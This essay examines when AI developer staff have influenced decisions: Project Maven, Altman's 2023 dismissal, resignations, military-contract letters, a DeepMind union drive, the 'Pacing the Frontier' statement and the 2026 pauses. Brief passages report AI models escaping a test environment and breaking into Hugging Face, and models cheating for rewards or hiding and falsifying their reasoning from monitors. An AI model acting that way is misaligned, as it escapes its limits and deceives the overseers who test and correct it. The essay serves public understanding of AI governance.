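In September 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of the contract in early 2018, from internal discussion and then from the press. About 4,000 employees, close to 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". Roughly a dozen resigned.

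Google staff could say what they thought about Maven, because the company had a tradition of open argument on internal forums and executives held debates about the project. But staff had no formal power over the contract. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told them that the company wouldn't renew it the following year. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

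Giving up the contract cost Google very little. The company had told staff that it was worth about $9 million. According to emails that reporters obtained, it was worth $15 million or more and might grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million was only about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in 2017. The value of employees' shares would barely have changed either way, so objectors who stayed gave up almost nothing, and colleagues who didn't mind the contract had no financial reason to defend it.

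The protest probably wasn't the only cause of the withdrawal. Months before the letter, a senior Google scientist had warned colleagues by email that the press would seize on any link between the company's AI and weapons. The victory didn't last, as Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*) and announced a contract for classified military work in April 2026.

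### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them and said it would match their pay. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board was replaced.

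This was the most successful staff revolt at an AI developer, but it wasn't about a model. A law firm's review later found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The revolt is still relevant to decisions to hold back a model, because it showed what staff could do if a board delayed one against their wishes.

It is hard to say why they signed, because all their likely motives favored signing. Many were loyal to Altman. The board had explained almost nothing, which procedural fairness theory predicts would anger people whatever they thought of him. Staff were also about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, about three times the valuation earlier that year, and the sale seemed unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

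The share sale can't explain all the signatures. OpenAI had only about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so around half of those who signed had been there for less than a year and probably had little to sell. But their unvested equity would also have lost value, and Microsoft's offer made signing fairly safe. Some may simply have followed their colleagues, since anyone who held out after the first 500 signatures would have been conspicuous. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that some staff feared the company would collapse and others feared retaliation if he came back.

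More than nine in ten staff signed, leaving too few non-signers for a researcher to learn much by comparing the two groups' equity, length of service and closeness to Altman.

### Two resignations in February 2026

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. His plans included writing poetry. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He did not name any decision that he wanted Anthropic to change. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) treated his departure as one of several warnings from people who worked on safety.

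Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which the company had just begun to test. She explained her decision in the New York Times two days after Sharma's announcement. People tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she worried that a company dependent on advertising revenue would be increasingly tempted to exploit what it knew. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, but she suggested alternatives, such as using profits from business customers to subsidise free access.

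Hitzig's case is closer than Sharma's to a dispute over a release, because she objected to a specific product and could explain why without revealing confidential test results. OpenAI went ahead anyway. It was looking for a way to pay for hundreds of millions of free users, and losing one researcher mattered little by comparison. The amount of equity either of them gave up isn't public.

### Military contracts in 2026

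Later that month, the Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on using Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse too. They argued that officials were playing the companies off against each other, and that this worked only as long as nobody knew the others' positions, which signing would reveal. The organisers verified signatures but let signatories remain anonymous to the public.

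On the first evening, Axios counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, or fewer than one in a thousand of Alphabet's employees and about one in 250 of OpenAI's. More people signed later, but the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk the next day. Hours after that, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the deal's terms allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

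In early March, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and would add explicit wording against domestic surveillance. Customers and outside experts were also complaining by then, so the change can't be credited to staff alone. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. Neither company's staff had much money directly at stake in a military contract, but the government's treatment of Anthropic had just shown how expensive a refusal could be.

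At Google DeepMind's London office, some staff have sought a right to bargain that management can't withdraw. On 5 May they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military, as Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports. According to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals*, 98% of DeepMind employees who voted within the CWU were in favour. Without the number of members, that percentage is weak evidence of support across the whole office. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

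Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a CWU officer's complaint that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it listened to both sides and acted in good faith. If the officer is right, this may be a case of Folger's frustration effect.

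*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 1 December 2026) reports that organisers expected a union vote soon among about 1,200 employees. No result is known yet. The organisers want the power to refuse projects on ethical grounds, particularly technology that automates killing, but they may not get it even if they win. Management argues that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The union might still gain influence by threatening to strike, because DeepMind can't easily replace its researchers.

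Union recruitment may get easier. A new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the union, resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she responded to the April contract with her own strike, combining sick leave and holiday to stop work. On leaving, she also published an employment contract that barred researchers for life from criticising DeepMind. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reports that other London employees were frustrated by such terms.

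Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering changing the clause retroactively, but the military contracts remain. A company can give staff more freedom to criticise a decision without changing it, as OpenAI's similar response to criticism of its exit agreements also shows.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest collective statement by AI staff so far appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several developers warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of progress.

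The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatures. The programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 in early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an early count by Andrew Trask that compared the number of signatures from each company with the number of people on LinkedIn who listed it as their employer.

| Employer | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
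|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles may be out of date and some belong to contractors. The Google figure is the least reliable. Its denominator looks like DeepMind's staff alone, rather than Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, but some signatories work elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business.

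Signing also carried little risk. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed too. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

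The signatories asked for tools that governments might use one day, not for a pause, so their request threatened nobody's income in the near future. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

A coordinated slowdown would also cost staff less than a pause by their company alone, because rivals couldn't use the time to overtake the company. Suppose a delay would reduce a company's value by 5% if it waited alone but by 1% if its rivals waited too. An employee with $3 million in equity would lose $150,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second. An employee could therefore sincerely support the statement and still oppose a delay at their own company.

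People with very different views signed it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that humanity had to slow the race down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI employee explicitly opposed stopping. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned in protest from his company, whose chief executive also signed.

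Mowshowitz thinks the drafters achieved this breadth deliberately. They separated preparation from action and left out how bad the worst outcomes might be, so people could sign without agreeing on whether to act or how severe the risk was. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the statement too soft and would have preferred it to say plainly that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording but expected that the word "stop" would have driven many people away. If he is right, the number of signatures depends heavily on the wording, and the 1,300 people who signed this statement might not all have signed a stronger one.

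The count could also understate how many people were worried. Ignoring people who signed without being worried, the share of staff who sign is

*s* = *q* × *p*,

where *q* is the fraction of staff who are worried and *p* is the chance that a worried person signs. Anthropic's 9.8% fits a company where 20% are worried and half of those sign. It fits equally well if 90% are worried and one in nine of them signs. OpenAI's staff could be just as worried as Anthropic's and only a third as likely to sign, perhaps because fewer of their friends were collecting signatures.

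Nearly a quarter of the people on the first day's list, 267 of the 1,134, withheld their names. That is a lot for a statement that their employers supported. Some may have feared their managers, while others may just have wanted to avoid hostile messages from strangers.

The statement's influence on policy is uncertain. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, shows that at least one member of Congress supported it within a week. A sceptical reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in November 2023, and that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little say in the end. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied in effect that officials know they lack expertise and can use such letters to justify acting. Either could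 be right, but the signatories made no commitment about what they would do if the government did nothing.

### The pauses of August 2026

In August, two weeks after the statement, OpenAI decided on its own to slow the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability. It also paused some other work. Altman had already said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. Nolan later wrote that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated security incidents, so Anthropic may have halted some work while rejecting a broader pause.

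OpenAI's pause was short. It began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after Axios reported the pause. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

Equity gave OpenAI's staff a reason to resist the pause, and the company was preparing to list its shares, but there is no known public protest by staff. This is only weak evidence against the idea that wealthy employees will fight any delay, because the wait was a few weeks and the company had promised to release the model. Nobody is known to have asked staff what they thought, either.

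Most public accounts of their reaction come from outsiders. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers were seriously worried because the problem was more widespread than they first thought. Andrew Freedman, of the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. If he is right, competition for staff can push a developer towards caution as well as speed. OpenAI had recently lost several people in safety and ethics roles, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. But Axios doesn't report why they left, so their departures are weak support for Freedman's view.

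Some senior staff wanted more caution. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go. Staff who accepted the pause were therefore following leaders who had become worried, which is much easier than accepting a delay imposed by an outside regulator.

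Some models go unreleased for reasons other than safety. In August, Anthropic described a model it called Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Because Anthropic was already using Model 2, the decision for staff to accept was its release within the company.

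### Fears about unreleased models

By late November, according to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether some future models should ever be released to the public. Researchers said models trained by trial and error were getting better at cheating to earn their rewards. They also said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Such a model could pass a safety test without being safe. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

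One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. This would preserve some revenue and therefore some of the value of employees' equity.

In their replies to Mills, both companies said they might slow down for safety, and neither disputed that staff are worried. But it is hard to judge how widespread the worry is, because the sources are anonymous. There were more than two dozen, and some of the people Axios spoke to were outside the companies. Even two dozen employees would be only about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn listed at the two companies in July. The claim that "many" employees doubt the models can be released safely is also a claim about colleagues' opinions, and worried people probably talk mostly to other worried people. Someone who thinks the models are fine also has less reason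 to contact a reporter.

Readers also can't tell whether a source ran the tests or heard about them secondhand. They don't know how much equity each source holds either, which would help show whether sources were speaking against their financial interest.

Still, more people may be worried than the small number of sources suggests. Talking to a reporter about unreleased models could get someone fired, so most people who agreed with the sources would presumably have kept quiet. Some named staff have said similar things. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". But executives haven't yet decided on the releases that worry these staff, so the accounts can't show whether staff would go along with those releases.

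### When objections succeeded

The cases differ in whether staff could credibly leave, whether leaders already agreed with them and how much the company stood to lose.

| Case | Threat to leave | Leaders' position | Cost of giving way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About a dozen resigned | Divided | Very small | Google let the contract lapse, then dropped its weapons ban in 2025 |
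| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | More than 90% threatened to go | Executives agreed, the board didn't | Directors lost their seats | Altman returned within five days |
| Advertising in ChatGPT, 2026 | One researcher resigned | Opposed | A new source of revenue | No change |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | No collective threat | Shared some concerns | Conflict with the government | OpenAI made the deal, then amended it |
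| DeepMind union, 2026 | At least one engineer resigned | Opposed | Military contracts | Possible change to a contract clause, ballot pending |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | None | Agreed | Almost nothing | Two companies endorsed it |

Staff succeeded when leaders already agreed with them, but their efforts may not have changed anything in those cases. For example, in June, before its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause.

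The threat to leave was most effective in November 2023, when nearly all staff made it together and one employer had offered to hire them all. This is the only case here in which staff forced the people in charge to reverse a decision they had just made and wanted to keep. But most of the executives and investors supported the staff. They would oppose a safety team that threatened to leave over a profitable release, and far fewer colleagues would support that team.

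Google probably gave way over Maven partly because it had little to lose. By 2026 military work had become more valuable and refusing it more dangerous, while the early signatures at Google were a small fraction of the 4,000 in 2018. The shared culture and bargaining power that Belfield described in 2020 seem to have weakened on military work at Google, even though the best researchers are harder to replace than ever.

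These influences tend to occur together, so six cases are too few to separate them. Leaders are more likely to agree when they have little to lose by agreeing, and staff are more willing to threaten to leave when their managers would leave too. The most informative case would be one in which a large share of the staff threatened to leave over a lucrative release that their executives wanted, but no such case is known.

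Staff who change their own company's decision also may not prevent the harm they object to. Other contractors carried on with Maven after Google left, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Similarly, if staff stop their company from deploying a dangerous model, a rival that is close to building its own could still deploy it. An objection that delays one company by a month helps most when that company is far ahead or when the others agree to wait.

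### What leaves no record

Since 2018, AI developers have released many models without public protest from their staff. Quiet acceptance leaves no record, so a history based on letters and resignations makes AI staff look more rebellious than they are. But silence can also hide objections. A DeepMind researcher whose contract forbids criticism for life and an Anthropic employee waiting for shares to vest may both look as content as someone who supports the release.

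The record is also a poor guide to how often objections succeed. People usually go public after they have failed to persuade their managers in private. Suppose that staff win half of their arguments in private, take all the others to the press and win a tenth of those. The public record would show a success rate of 10%, but the true rate would be

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%.

But if managers ignore most private objections and staff drop them, the few public victories will make objecting look more effective than it is.

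A better study would cover every major release at one developer over several years, including those that drew no public protest, and use internal records to establish who objected to each, on what grounds and what the company did next. Developers already have some of this material, such as the staff feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports.
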